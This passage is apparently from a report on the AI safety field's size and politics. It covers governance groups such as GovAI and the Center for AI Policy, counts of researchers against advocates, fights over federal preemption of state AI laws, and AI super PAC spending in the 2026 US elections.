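Some of GovAI's growth went into work other than preventing catastrophes. Its researchers also studied whether data centers are cheaper to build in the United Arab Emirates than in the United States, how AI affects lawyers' productivity, and how the US Department of Labor could track job losses. These are reasonable subjects for an AI governance institute, but counting all 40 staff as working on AI safety would overstate the field's size.

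Staff working on AI safety policy are even harder to count at RAND and CSET, the Georgetown think tank, because both also study many subjects that have little to do with AI safety. Including every RAND employee would greatly inflate the total, but leaving RAND out would omit an important employer of AI policy researchers. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy is easier to classify because it works only on AI policy.

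### What advocates do

According to its tax filing, ARI spent $1.36 million on advocacy and lobbying in 2024, $0.54 million on policy research and $0.18 million on communications and coalitions. The rest went to management and fundraising. The advocacy spending included $467,500 for outside lobbying firms. ARI's head of government affairs, a former chief of staff to Senator Amy Klobuchar, earned $463,000 including benefits, compared with the executive director's $261,000.

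Lobbyists rely on other staff to prepare for their meetings. ARI's *Legislative Analyst* advertisement describes someone who researches legislation so that senior staff can plan how to approach policymakers. Communications staff try to get the group's arguments into the news, and the coalitions director looks for other organizations that will support a bill. Federal law requires regular disclosure of lobbying costs, and ARI (2024) reported $230,000 in one filing that October.

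ARI mostly recruited from politics and government, so its growth took few people away from technical research. At least 14 of the 36 people on its team page had worked for Congress or a federal agency, and only two list experience at MATS, a research program in Berkeley.

Other groups specialize:

- The Secure AI Project works on state bills. Besides co-sponsoring SB 53, it worked closely with the legislators behind New York's RAISE Act.
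- Encode works at both state and federal level.
- ControlAI, which began in London, lobbies legislators for limits on superintelligent AI.
- The AI Policy Institute runs opinion polls and takes the results to policymakers in both parties. It planned to spend about a quarter of its 2026 budget on polling, research and events, and more than half on its core staff.

Staff also move between these groups, so a hire that makes one group larger doesn't always make the field larger. For example, Nathan Calvin was the Action Fund's senior policy counsel in 2024 and later became Encode's general counsel.

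PauseAI depends more on volunteers. It wants governments to halt the development of the most advanced AI, and its US branch had more than 15 local groups in 2025. These groups hold information sessions, contact elected officials and lobby in their home districts. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes this as a departure from the field's usual approach, in which experts work quietly inside governments, think tanks and AI companies.

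Protest has been a small part of AI safety work so far. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, said its protests were often tiny because people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". In 2025 a handful of activists in the San Francisco Bay Area, Britain and India went on hunger strike, including one who spent a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices. A count of paid staff would miss most of this activity, but the activity takes far fewer hours than the work of a large professional organization.

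### Placing people in government

Some organizations try to influence policy by supplying governments with staff. The best known in the United States is the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which recruits specialists in AI and other new technologies and places them as fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. A congressional office may have one aide who handles AI along with several other subjects, so a full-time specialist can greatly improve the office's understanding of AI.

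GovAI does something similar on a smaller scale. In 2025 it lent researchers to Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and to the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies. Markus Anderljung, its director of policy and research, had earlier worked on loan at the UK Cabinet Office, before he helped write the EU's code of practice.

GovAI's main training program is a three-month fellowship in which participants do a supervised research project and meet people in the field. It took 81 fellows in 2025 (74 according to the director's introduction to the annual report), up from 36 in 2024. Applications rose from 9,700 to 18,000. Former fellows and visiting researchers went on to the US Senate, the UK AI Security Institute, AI companies and other think tanks.

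About 60% of GovAI's former fellows had a long-term job in AI governance a year after finishing. Many of them would probably have found such a job anyway, since GovAI accepted fewer than 1% of applicants and could choose people who were already well qualified. The figure shows that the program supplies the field with people, but not how many careers it changed.

Fellowships that place people in government also make the field harder to measure, because most counts leave out government staff. A program that places many fellows in government could therefore appear to have produced fewer governance workers than one that sends them all to nonprofits.

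### The rise and closure of the Center for AI Policy

CAIP started in 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had political experience. Thomas Larsen was its founding chief executive. Its first funding came from private donors and the Lightspeed Grants program, according to CAIP's *Introducing the Center for AI Policy and we're hiring*. The group wanted Congress to create a federal authority that would license advanced AI systems, monitor AI hardware and have the power to shut models down in an emergency.

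CAIP asked for much more than most policy groups did. It was also unusually direct about its reasons, and told congressional staff that it was trying to prevent human extinction. It did not ask for an immediate pause in AI development, because staff tended to lose interest when someone raised the idea.

Most of the original volunteers left soon after CAIP made its first professional hires in the winter of 2023. Jason Green-Lowe, a lawyer who had joined to write legislation, took over as executive director. CAIP then recruited people who knew AI safety and people who knew Washington, and tried to teach each group what the other knew. One policy analyst moved from technical work to governance after four years in academic research on subjects that included interpretability.

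By 2025 CAIP had held 406 meetings with congressional staff, or roughly 50 every three months. It had two lobbyists to cover 535 members of Congress and about 250 committees and subcommittees. Much of their work was basic education. In December 2024, people in at least five offices were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover employees of AI developers. A few months later, the director of a member's local office asked for material explaining what a data center was.

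CAIP also held briefings, social events for congressional staff and a demonstration day, where 14 university teams showed staff and Representative Bill Foster what AI systems could do. It published its model bill in April 2024. The second version, a year later, relied more on private auditors and less on a new agency, which CAIP hoped would attract Republicans.

CAIP's results are hard to judge. Three congressional offices accepted its edits to their draft bills, but none of the three bills passed. CAIP endorsed about a dozen bills and was the only group listed as a supporter of one that would have funded better screening of synthetic DNA orders. After the closure, a former employee wrote that nobody really knew what impact CAIP had had. Its relationships with congressional staff might have helped when Congress was ready to act, but CAIP didn't last long enough to find out.

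CAIP's finances collapsed in a few months. In 2024 Green-Lowe found raising money easier than hiring, and some donors gave six-figure sums after a single half-hour call. CAIP built a team of ten that cost at least $1.6 million a year. In 2025 its income fell by more than half. It asked at least eight funders for help, including Open Philanthropy and Longview Philanthropy, and none agreed. By May it had about $150,000 left, enough for roughly a month.

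CAIP stopped most of its work in June 2025 and laid off most of its staff. It kept a small reserve so it could still review important federal bills confidentially and support a network of volunteers. It estimated that it would need about $150,000 a month for at least six months, or $900,000, to restart properly.

### Did funders or CAIP cause the closure?

Green-Lowe and the former employee both blamed funders' preference for research. They argued that most AI safety grantmakers have research backgrounds and so favor projects like their own work. A research group can show a funder a finished paper within months, while a lobbying group may have nothing to show until Congress acts. The former employee also thought funders set too high a standard for advocacy because they worried that a clumsy campaign could make AI safety a partisan issue.

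But the former employee admitted that CAIP had made serious mistakes. It had hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise. Staff disagreed about the group's direction, and two members of the founding team left early. Several people who knew the funders said these problems mattered more than any general reluctance to fund advocacy, so the former employee came to give the problems more weight.

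Other groups' finances support that view. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had earlier funded CAIP, also gave money to the Action Fund and Encode, and Open Philanthropy had recommended a large grant to ARI. ARI's income rose tenfold in 2024 and the Action Fund's rose fivefold, so at least some donors were willing to pay for lobbying.

Funders may still have disliked CAIP's kind of advocacy. CAIP wanted stricter laws than ARI did and talked more openly about extinction. A funder could have supported lobbying in general but thought this approach too risky, or concluded that another group would use the money better. The funders gave no detailed public explanation, and Green-Lowe said none of them had shared specific criticisms with him, so it isn't possible to tell which of these reasons influenced them.

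CAIP's own problems probably explain much of why it closed while similar groups grew. Funders' caution about lobbying may explain why no one gave it time to fix them. Because advocacy received only a small share of AI safety funding, a group in trouble had few other funders to turn to, and CAIP had even fewer because it was a 501(c)(4).

### Green-Lowe's count of researchers and advocates

While CAIP was running out of money, Green-Lowe estimated how many people in US AI governance did each kind of job. He counted 202.5 full-time equivalent (FTE) researchers and 55.75 FTE advocates, a ratio of 3.6 to 1, and was confident that the true ratio was between 3 and 4. He reported the estimate in *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a series of posts that argued for moving resources from research to advocacy.

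He classified people by job title, using organizations' websites and some LinkedIn profiles. He counted fellows and policy analysts as researchers, and people in government relations, communications and public engagement as advocates. He divided managers and support staff according to what their organization mainly did, and counted some people as half-time if they also worked on other subjects.

The count left out:

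- government employees;
- professors without a link to a policy or advocacy organization;
- technical alignment researchers;
- staff of groups that focus on recruiting, training or fundraising;
- people who opposed any active governance of AI;
- the ten staff of CAIP, who he expected would soon leave the field.

The count of 258 included people who wouldn't describe themselves as working on AI safety, as long as they seemed to support some kind of AI governance, so it is not an estimate of how many governance specialists belonged to the AI safety field. Because it excluded technical researchers, it also can't show whether governance grew faster than technical work.

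Green-Lowe had an obvious interest in the result, because the first post in his series was partly an appeal for donations to CAIP and a shortage of advocates was a good reason to donate. He also kept the list of names and organizations private, because many groups in Washington prefer not to advertise their interest in catastrophic risk. He offered to show it to people with a legitimate reason, but readers can't check his decisions. Compiling the list took him a few hours, and he described some of his classifications as snap judgments.

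None of this means that he exaggerated, and some of his choices lowered the ratio. He left out research positions in Britain, including 32 at GovAI by his count, and all 22 staff of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. Leaving out CAIP raised the ratio, which would have been 3.1 to 1 if he had counted all ten of its staff as advocates.

Classifying staff by job title is a bigger problem. Of the 36 people on ARI's team page, 16 have policy or research titles, such as policy analyst or policy director. Another 11 work in government affairs, legislative analysis, communications or coalitions, and the other nine are leaders, operations staff and fundraisers. Under Green-Lowe's rules, ARI would have more researchers than advocates, even though the page describes the whole team as dedicated to AI policy advocacy.

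In 2024, however, ARI spent 2.5 times as much on advocacy and lobbying as on policy research. The discrepancy could mean that ARI hired more researchers as it grew, but its analysts also do both research and advocacy. According to ARI's *Policy Analyst* advertisement, they develop the group's positions and help with its advocacy. In another advertisement, ARI asks for experience in turning research into "advocacy-ready products" that colleagues can use.

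If Green-Lowe had counted 16 more people like these as advocates instead of researchers, his ratio of researchers to advocates would have fallen from 3.6 to 2.6. He recognized part of the problem and tried a correction, assuming that every researcher spends a tenth of their time on advocacy and is half as effective at it as a professional. That gave about 180 researchers and 65 advocates, or 2.8 to 1.

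Green-Lowe's finding that researchers outnumber advocates is fairly secure because it holds under all of these assumptions, but the exact ratio is not. He also believed the imbalance was a mistake, which is a separate question, since one good study can serve many advocates.

### Has the balance changed since 2025?

Nobody appears to have published a newer count that separates researchers from advocates. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* found 489 FTEs, nearly twice Green-Lowe's total, at 45 non-technical organizations (another version lists 49). But the analysis groups policy research with advocacy, so it doesn't show whether his ratio has changed.

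The available figures suggest that both advocacy and research staff grew. CAIP's closure eliminated ten positions, most of them in advocacy or supporting it, but ARI added more than that. GovAI hired more researchers and planned to open an office in Washington, which would make some of them part of the US field.

ARI's growth alone can't have closed the gap between the number of advocates and researchers. ARI listed 28 more people in 2026 than it had employed in 2024. Even if all 28 were advocates missing from Green-Lowe's count, and no research group had hired anyone since, there would still be 2.4 researchers for each advocate. Without any growth in research staff, the field would have needed about 147 more advocates for the two groups to be equal in size. Election campaigns brought new political staff into the field in 2026, but many of those jobs were temporary.

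A change in training may matter more over the next few years. The former CAIP employee complained in 2025 that more than ten fellowships trained people for AI safety research and none prepared them for advocacy. GovAI has since responded to what it calls an urgent demand for non-research staff by planning a new track in its London fellowship for summer 2026, open to people with experience in communications, policy, issue advocacy, events, operations or fundraising. The trial is small, and some participants will end up supporting researchers, but it would bring experienced campaigners into a program designed for researchers.

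## How did federal preemption and elections draw in political money?

Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In 2025 and 2026 President Trump and Republicans in Congress tried several times to preempt state AI laws, but Congress never passed the necessary legislation. Technology investors and OpenAI's president funded a network of super PACs to elect candidates who would support a single national rule. Supporters of AI safety laws, including many Anthropic employees, funded a rival network. By early November 2026 AI-focused super PACs had spent more than $70 million on congressional races, most of it from groups that wanted stronger regulation.

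### Attempts to override state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Trying to save the moratorium, Republican senators cut it to five years and applied it only to states seeking a share of a new $500 million federal fund for broadband and AI infrastructure (The Markup, 2025). Some Republicans outside Congress, including Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, opposed the moratorium. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. Eight days later Senator Wiener announced the transparency version of SB 53, which the House's moratorium would probably have blocked.

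Republican leaders tried again that autumn through the annual defense bill. Congress passes one almost every year, so members often use it to carry proposals that would fail on their own. The leaders could not find enough support and dropped the idea in December.

Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered most burdensome, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so the administration had to rely on lawsuits, funding and political pressure.

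The order did not stop states from passing AI safety laws. Hochul signed the RAISE Act later that month, SB 53 took effect in January, and Illinois passed its own law in 2026. In Utah, the White House pressed a Republican legislator, Doug Fiefia, to drop an AI transparency bill. He criticized AI super PACs in his state Senate campaign and won in June, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Such pressure may still have discouraged legislators elsewhere from proposing bills, an effect that a list of new laws would not show.

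By summer 2026, Trump was urging Congress to preempt what he called "cumbersome" state laws (Jenkins, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, 2026). House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said that overriding state laws would be the foundation of any Republican AI bill (CNBC, *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections*, 2026). The bipartisan FRONTIER Act also contained preemption language.

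### One national rule or fifty

Supporters of preemption argue that companies can't easily follow different rules in every state, and that the burden would help China overtake the United States. When Trump signed his order, he said the country had to be unified because China was, according to an article in The Greek Courier (2026). There is also a democratic argument for preemption. Developers usually sell the same model everywhere, so the strictest large state can in effect make policy for people who never voted for its legislators.

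The cost argument is weak for SB 53 and RAISE, which are very similar and mostly bind large companies that can afford to track two reporting deadlines. It is stronger for the many other state AI laws that also apply to small businesses, on subjects such as hiring.

Opponents replied that Congress had no federal safeguards ready to replace the state laws. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, told CNBC that members of both parties disliked "preempting with nothing". Few opponents rejected preemption in principle. Brad Carson, a co-founder of Public First Action, said preemption would be a natural part of a comprehensive federal law. Many Democrats had recently supported a children's online safety bill that set a federal minimum and let states go further.

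The dispute is therefore mostly about what a federal law would contain. If the federal rules are a minimum, companies still have to follow stricter state rules, so the industry doesn't get the uniformity it wants. If they are a maximum, their quality matters much more, because states can't make up for weak rules by passing stricter ones.

### Who pays for the two networks

Leading the Future started in August 2025, a month after the Senate rejected the moratorium. It promised to support candidates "aligned with the pro-AI agenda" (Piper, 2026, *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*). Its main super PAC passes money to two others, Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. It also funds Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) that advocates for federal rules the industry likes.

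Most of the network's money came from a few people. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm that fought SB 1047, gave $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million together. The network copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that built up a very large fund before the 2024 election and used it to attack some of the industry's critics and support friendly candidates in both parties.

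Public First Action is a 501(c)(4) that wants stronger safeguards and has fought efforts to preempt state laws. It has three associated super PACs: Public First, which works with both parties; Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats; and Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans. Its co-founders, Chris Stewart and Carson, are former members of Congress, one from each party.

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. It restricted both gifts to public education and policy work, and barred the group from using them to influence the election of any candidate for federal, state or local office (Anthropic, 2026). The title of Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) is therefore misleading.

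The restriction may matter less than it appears, because an organization can shift its other money to elections. If Public First Action had already planned to spend $40 million on public education, Anthropic's gifts would have let it spend the same amount from other donors on elections. The gifts freed up no money for campaigns if the group would otherwise have done less public education, and nobody outside the group can tell which happened.

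### Money raised, pledged and spent

Leading the Future told CNBC that it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025. A press article that Encode AI reposted after the June 2026 primary put the total at more than $75 million. The higher figure may include pledges that donors had not yet paid. Donors can also withdraw pledges. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because OpenAI employees objected.

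Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million by June 2026, including $20 million in ten days (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*). Anthropic had made only its first gift by then, so other donors had given at least $60 million. If the $80 million was all cash, Anthropic's July gift raised the total to at least $100 million.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
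|---|---|---|
| Raised, by the group's own count | $125 million by the end of 2025 | Over $80 million by June 2026 |
| Spent on congressional races by the end of June 2026 | Over $24 million | $20 million |
| Held by its super PACs at the end of June 2026 | $31.5 million in the main one | About $2.1 million in all three |

Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) described the safety groups as far behind in fundraising, only weeks after Public First Action announced its $80 million. The last row explains the discrepancy. Super PACs have to report their cash to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), but the nonprofit that held most of Public First's money does not.

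Two trackers use FEC records to estimate what AI super PACs spent on the election. The writer Molly White's Tech Influence Watch counted $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The news site Transformer's tracker counted $72.3 million as of 6 November, Gage reported. Groups that favored stronger rules spent $44.4 million of that (61%), and industry groups spent $27.9 million. Both totals may change because committees had until 3 December to file their full post-election reports.

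Leading the Future ended the election with just over $20 million in the bank. If it raised $75 million, it paid out about $55 million, about twice the $27.9 million in Transformer's tracker. Some of the difference probably went to running costs and to Build American AI, whose issue advertising would not count as spending on candidates. The trackers also miss some spending or classify it differently.

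### Gifts from people who work at AI companies

Employees also gave directly to candidates. In the 2026 election, a person could give a campaign up to $3,500 for the primary and another $3,500 for the general election. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* found 302 such gifts from Anthropic employees by the end of March, worth more than $880,000. The average was more than $12,500 per donor, which implies about 70 donors. OpenAI employees had made 162 gifts worth more than $300,000, and many of the largest donors there appeared to work on safety.

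Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, received $186,000 from Anthropic employees for his congressional campaign, and Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, received more than $110,000 for his. These sums are small next to a super PAC's budget, but a campaign can spend them on staff or rallies and decide what message they support. A super PAC may run ads the candidate doesn't want.

Some employees also gave to super PACs, which have no contribution limits. In the second quarter of 2026, employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave more than $2 million to the Public First super PAC, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million, according to Axios. Another group, Guardrails Alliance, raised $11.7 million for its super PAC and 501(c)(4), partly from technology workers and teachers' unions.

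Several of these donors were technical safety researchers, such as Jan Leike, who led Anthropic's alignment science team until May 2026. They funded political work without leaving technical research, so their donations would affect a comparison of spending but not a count of staff.

Donors outside the companies often described their gifts as defensive. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund, told Curi that he began giving after seeing Leading the Future's early fundraising. He worried that politicians would stay silent about AI if a rich group threatened to attack anyone who spoke up.

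### The campaign over Alex Bores

Bores ran in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District, in Manhattan, which Jerrold Nadler was leaving after more than 30 years in Congress. In November 2025 Leading the Future chose him as its first target. Weigel (2025) observed in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that Bores was not then close to being the front-runner.

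Leading the Future supported the version of the RAISE Act that Hochul eventually accepted. According to CNBC, the group opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for the stronger version. It may also have wanted to warn other legislators. Adam Kovacevich, the head of Chamber of Progress, argued that super PACs on both sides used races like this one to signal that legislators who write strict AI bills should expect either attacks or help.

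Reports agree that Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores. They differ on how much AI safety groups spent for him, because they count different groups:

- Stan reported about $15 million from Public First.
- Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, gave $19 million for all the pro-safety AI super PACs.
- Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that the two main networks spent $21.3 million for and against Bores combined, which would put Public First's share at about $13 million.

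One of the other groups was DREAM NYC, a super PAC that began with a $50,000 gift from an Anthropic employee. The companies themselves did not do the spending, despite what Rogelberg's title suggests. Brockman gave in a personal capacity, and Anthropic had barred the use of its gifts in elections.

On 23 June 2026 Bores finished second. The winner, Assemblymember Micah Lasher, took 39% of the vote, and Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, came third. Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on new data centers, but Leading the Future had not attacked him. In his victory speech he said he would not take his cues from either of the big AI companies. Lasher had received substantial outside help too, including $10 million from former mayor Michael Bloomberg.

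After Bores lost, Leading the Future's co-founder Josh Vlasto said only that the network would keep backing candidates who wanted a national framework. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios that Bores had polled in single digits before the attacks, and that the backlash had brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. In the article that Encode AI reposted, a person familiar with the network's strategy said the network was unlikely to run another negative campaign on that scale.

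Calvin's explanation is plausible but incomplete. Bores also gained from at least $13 million of friendly advertising, and nobody can separate the effect of the ads from that of the backlash. Public First didn't get what it wanted either. Kovacevich said that the safety groups had hoped to show they could elect a prominent champion of AI regulation, and they failed despite having about twice their opponents' money. The district will still have a representative who supports AI regulation, as it would have if neither network had spent anything.

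Sledge found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on all the congressional primaries, so 42% of that went to this one district.

### The November results

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026, taking more than 40 House seats from Republicans. Leading the Future had grown cautious after the primaries and spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Its largest competitive bet was on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Estimates of the network's spending on Graham range from $3.2 million in Transformer's tracker to $4.8 million in press reports.

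Gage lists the main results for each network:

| | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Jared Moskowitz (Democrat, Florida 25th); candidates in safe seats | Darline Graham (South Carolina Senate), Aaron Flint (Montana 1st), Laurie Buckhout (North Carolina 1st), all Republicans |
| Public First, Democrats | Scott Wiener (California 11th), Manny Rutinel (Colorado 8th), Brian Poindexter (Ohio 7th), Bob Brooks (Pennsylvania 7th) | |
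| Public First, Republicans | Pete Ricketts (Nebraska Senate) | Carlos De La Cruz (Texas 35th), Rhett Marques (Alabama 2nd), Scott Singer (Florida 25th), Alex Mealer (Texas 9th) |

Wiener, the main author of California's frontier AI laws, won the San Francisco seat in Congress that Nancy Pelosi was giving up. Pelosi had opposed SB 1047.

These results are a poor measure of how well each network campaigned, because some of the money went to primaries months earlier. Public First spent $960,000 to help Marques in his primary, and Leading the Future spent $509,000 to help Buckhout in hers (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*). Both candidates won their primaries and then lost in November.

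High win rates are even less informative. By July, 25 of the 28 candidates that Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, but super PACs often give modest sums to candidates who were going to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake, the model for Leading the Future, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

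Two groups that campaigned against the AI industry, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, opposed ten candidates between them, and all ten lost. Tomorrow Together opposed six and Guardrails Alliance five, with both opposing Jon Husted, the Republican Senate candidate in Ohio. But most of the ten were Republicans, in a year when Republicans lost almost everywhere. Gage also warned that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the swing to the Democrats.

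### Did AI decide votes?

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) argued that anger about data centers helped Democrats win. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quoted a Semafor report that voters opposed data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures and that Democrats ran advertisements against technology companies or data centers in more than 130 races for Congress and governor. In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote.

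Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concluded that AI did not seem to have decided votes, except in some local contests. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, considered the effect on Congress unclear and noted that more voters cited other concerns, such as corruption and the cost of living. In earlier polling by Blue Rose Research, AI had risen faster than any other issue but ranked only 29th of 39 in importance.

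Much of this disagreement comes from confusing whether voters cared about AI with whether it changed their votes. A voter can call AI a major factor and still vote for the same party as always. The exit poll shows that many people cared about AI, but not how many would have voted differently if it had not been an issue.

The data center votes are also weak evidence of how voters view laws like the RAISE Act. A resident may oppose a data center because of electricity bills, noise or water use, and have no opinion on how a company should test its models for dangerous capabilities.

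Public First's results are a better test, because the network supported candidates in both parties who were open to AI safeguards. All four Democrats in the table won, and four of the five Republicans lost. If support for safeguards had been decisive, the Republicans should have done better. Nine races are too few to be conclusive, and such a large national swing could have hidden a smaller effect. But party mattered far more than a candidate's position on AI.

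The elections could still affect AI policy by changing what politicians fear. Fairshake had influence partly because members of Congress believed it could end their careers. After Bores came close to winning and Graham lost, opposing the AI industry looks less dangerous than it did in 2025.

### Criticism of the donors

Public First Action asks AI companies to be transparent but doesn't name its own donors. Transformer calculated in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* that the nonprofit had passed super PACs at least $5.5 million from undisclosed donors other than Anthropic. The amount later grew, and in the second quarter of 2026 alone the nonprofit gave nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy. Transformer's criticism is more notable because its main donor, Coefficient Giving, also funds much of the AI safety field.

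Public First Action declined to discuss its donors. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who had given $500,000 to its super PAC under his own name, said the arrangement seemed "pretty standard". Many political groups do use it, and it is legal, but voters still can't find out who is trying to persuade them.

Leading the Future isn't fully transparent either. It names its super PACs' donors, but Build American AI doesn't have to disclose its funders. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Sledge reported in October 2026 that the network had also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog group alleged that this broke federal disclosure rules. The network did not respond to Sledge's request for comment.

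Another objection is that AI companies and their leaders should not pay to influence the people who will regulate them. Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that works on campaign finance law, counted more than $180 million in political gifts from the industry's companies, executives and investors in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). The total includes gifts from Anthropic, OpenAI's leaders and Andreessen Horowitz. The group argues that money on this scale drowns out ordinary voters, whichever policy it supports. Leading the Future's supporters argue that regulation protects established companies, because a large developer can afford compliance costs that a start-up can't.

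Anthropic answers that it supports rules that would restrict its own business. When it announced its second gift, it called for mandatory testing, independent evaluation, civil penalties, and government power to slow or block the release of dangerous models. Regulators would be most likely to use that last power against the most capable models, so a company that only wanted to keep out small competitors would have little reason to ask for it. But Anthropic also asked for tighter limits on exports of advanced chips and on foreign companies copying American models, which would help it commercially.

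Supporters of Public First Action also argue that if the group stopped spending, Leading the Future would spend on elections unopposed. That is a reasonable argument for having a second network, but it doesn't justify keeping donors secret, since Public First Action could oppose Leading the Future just as well if it named them. It also doesn't answer the Campaign Legal Center, which wants limits on both sides' spending.

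### Federal bills in December 2026

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compared three major proposals for regulating frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. They would also leave stronger state laws in force, so they offer the industry much less preemption than Republican leaders had sought.

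| | Main backer | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Representative Lori Trahan, Democrat | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff, Democrat | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | A discussion draft with one Republican supporter | Government evaluators inside AI companies; developers liable when their models harm third parties in unintended ways; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow; most measures start only after 18 months |

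None of these bills is law. Unfinished bills expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Hashim expected the new Congress to pass a bill stronger than the original FRONTIER Act within the first few months of 2027.

That forecast may be too optimistic. On the morning after the election, Hashim estimated that Democrats could end up with 56 senators and 261 representatives. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. If Trump then vetoed the bill, an override would take two thirds of each house, which on those numbers means 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives.

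## Did governance or technical research gain people faster?

Governance probably grew faster than technical research in percentage terms between 2022 and 2025, but estimates of the gap vary widely. The best-known totals for those years imply that governance grew 70% a year and technical research 27%. A recalculation from the 2025 figures alone gives about 15% a year for governance and 9% for technical research since the end of 2023, and excluding one employer, the EU's AI Office, eliminates that difference. Nobody appears to have published a comparable count for 2026.

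### The 2022 and 2025 totals

Stephen McAleese twice listed organizations working on AI safety and estimated how many full-time equivalents (FTEs) each one had. His *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) put the field at about 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs, and his *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* put it at 620 and 489. Technical staff roughly doubled between the two estimates, growing 27% a year, while non-technical staff grew almost fivefold, or 70% a year.

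The technical total was slightly too high because McAleese had listed Apart Research, which runs research programs and hackathons, twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. After a reader noticed, he replaced the two rows with a single entry of 30 and lowered the total to 604. The 2022 totals were also rounded up, from 277 for technical research and 86 for non-technical work. With the more exact figures, technical research grew by 30% a year and non-technical work by 78%.

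"Non-technical" is a broader category than governance. McAleese labeled 223 of the 489 non-technical FTEs as governance and 79 as advocacy. Most of the others were in a general research category that included think tanks, philosophers and the staff of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). His technical list also includes 48 FTEs at MATS, Constellation and the London Initiative for AI Safety, which mainly train or host researchers and would count as field-building under a stricter definition.

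The 2022 figures are a weak starting point, especially for governance. McAleese wrote that he had researched the technical estimate more and that technical work was easier to define. His range for non-technical staff was 41 to 203. He got it by adding up every organization's lowest estimate and, separately, every organization's highest, which exaggerates the uncertainty, but one reader who knew several of the groups argued for a total of only about 55.

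Another estimate, from December 2022, shows how much the starting ratio depended on the method. It combined three approaches:

| Approach | Technical FTEs | Governance FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| A database of AI safety organizations and their staff | 196 | 151 |
| A broader estimate that included more academics | 580 | 100 |
| McAleese's own figures, slightly reclassified | 267 | 81 |

If governance started with 151 people, it grew by 48% a year instead of 78%. If technical research started with 580, it barely grew, although the 580 includes many academics whom McAleese's 2025 count leaves out.

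### How much of the growth came from a wider search?

McAleese named 12 non-technical organizations in 2022 and 45 in 2025. Some of the 33 additions were new, but others, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and AI Now, had existed for years. Comparing the totals makes their employees look like new recruits, even if they had been in the same job since 2019.

Matching the two lists by organization shows how large this problem is. The table uses the corrected technical figures.

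| | Technical FTEs | Non-technical FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| **2022 count** | | |
| Named organizations | 197 | 76 |
| "Other" people | 80 | 10 |
| Total | 277 | 86 |
| **2025 count** | | |
| Organizations already named in 2022 | 223 | 166 |
| Organizations that existed by 2022 but weren't named then | 143 | 128 |
| Other organizations founded in 2023 | 131 | 88 |
| Organizations founded in 2024 or 2025 | 107 | 107 |
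| Total | 604 | 489 |

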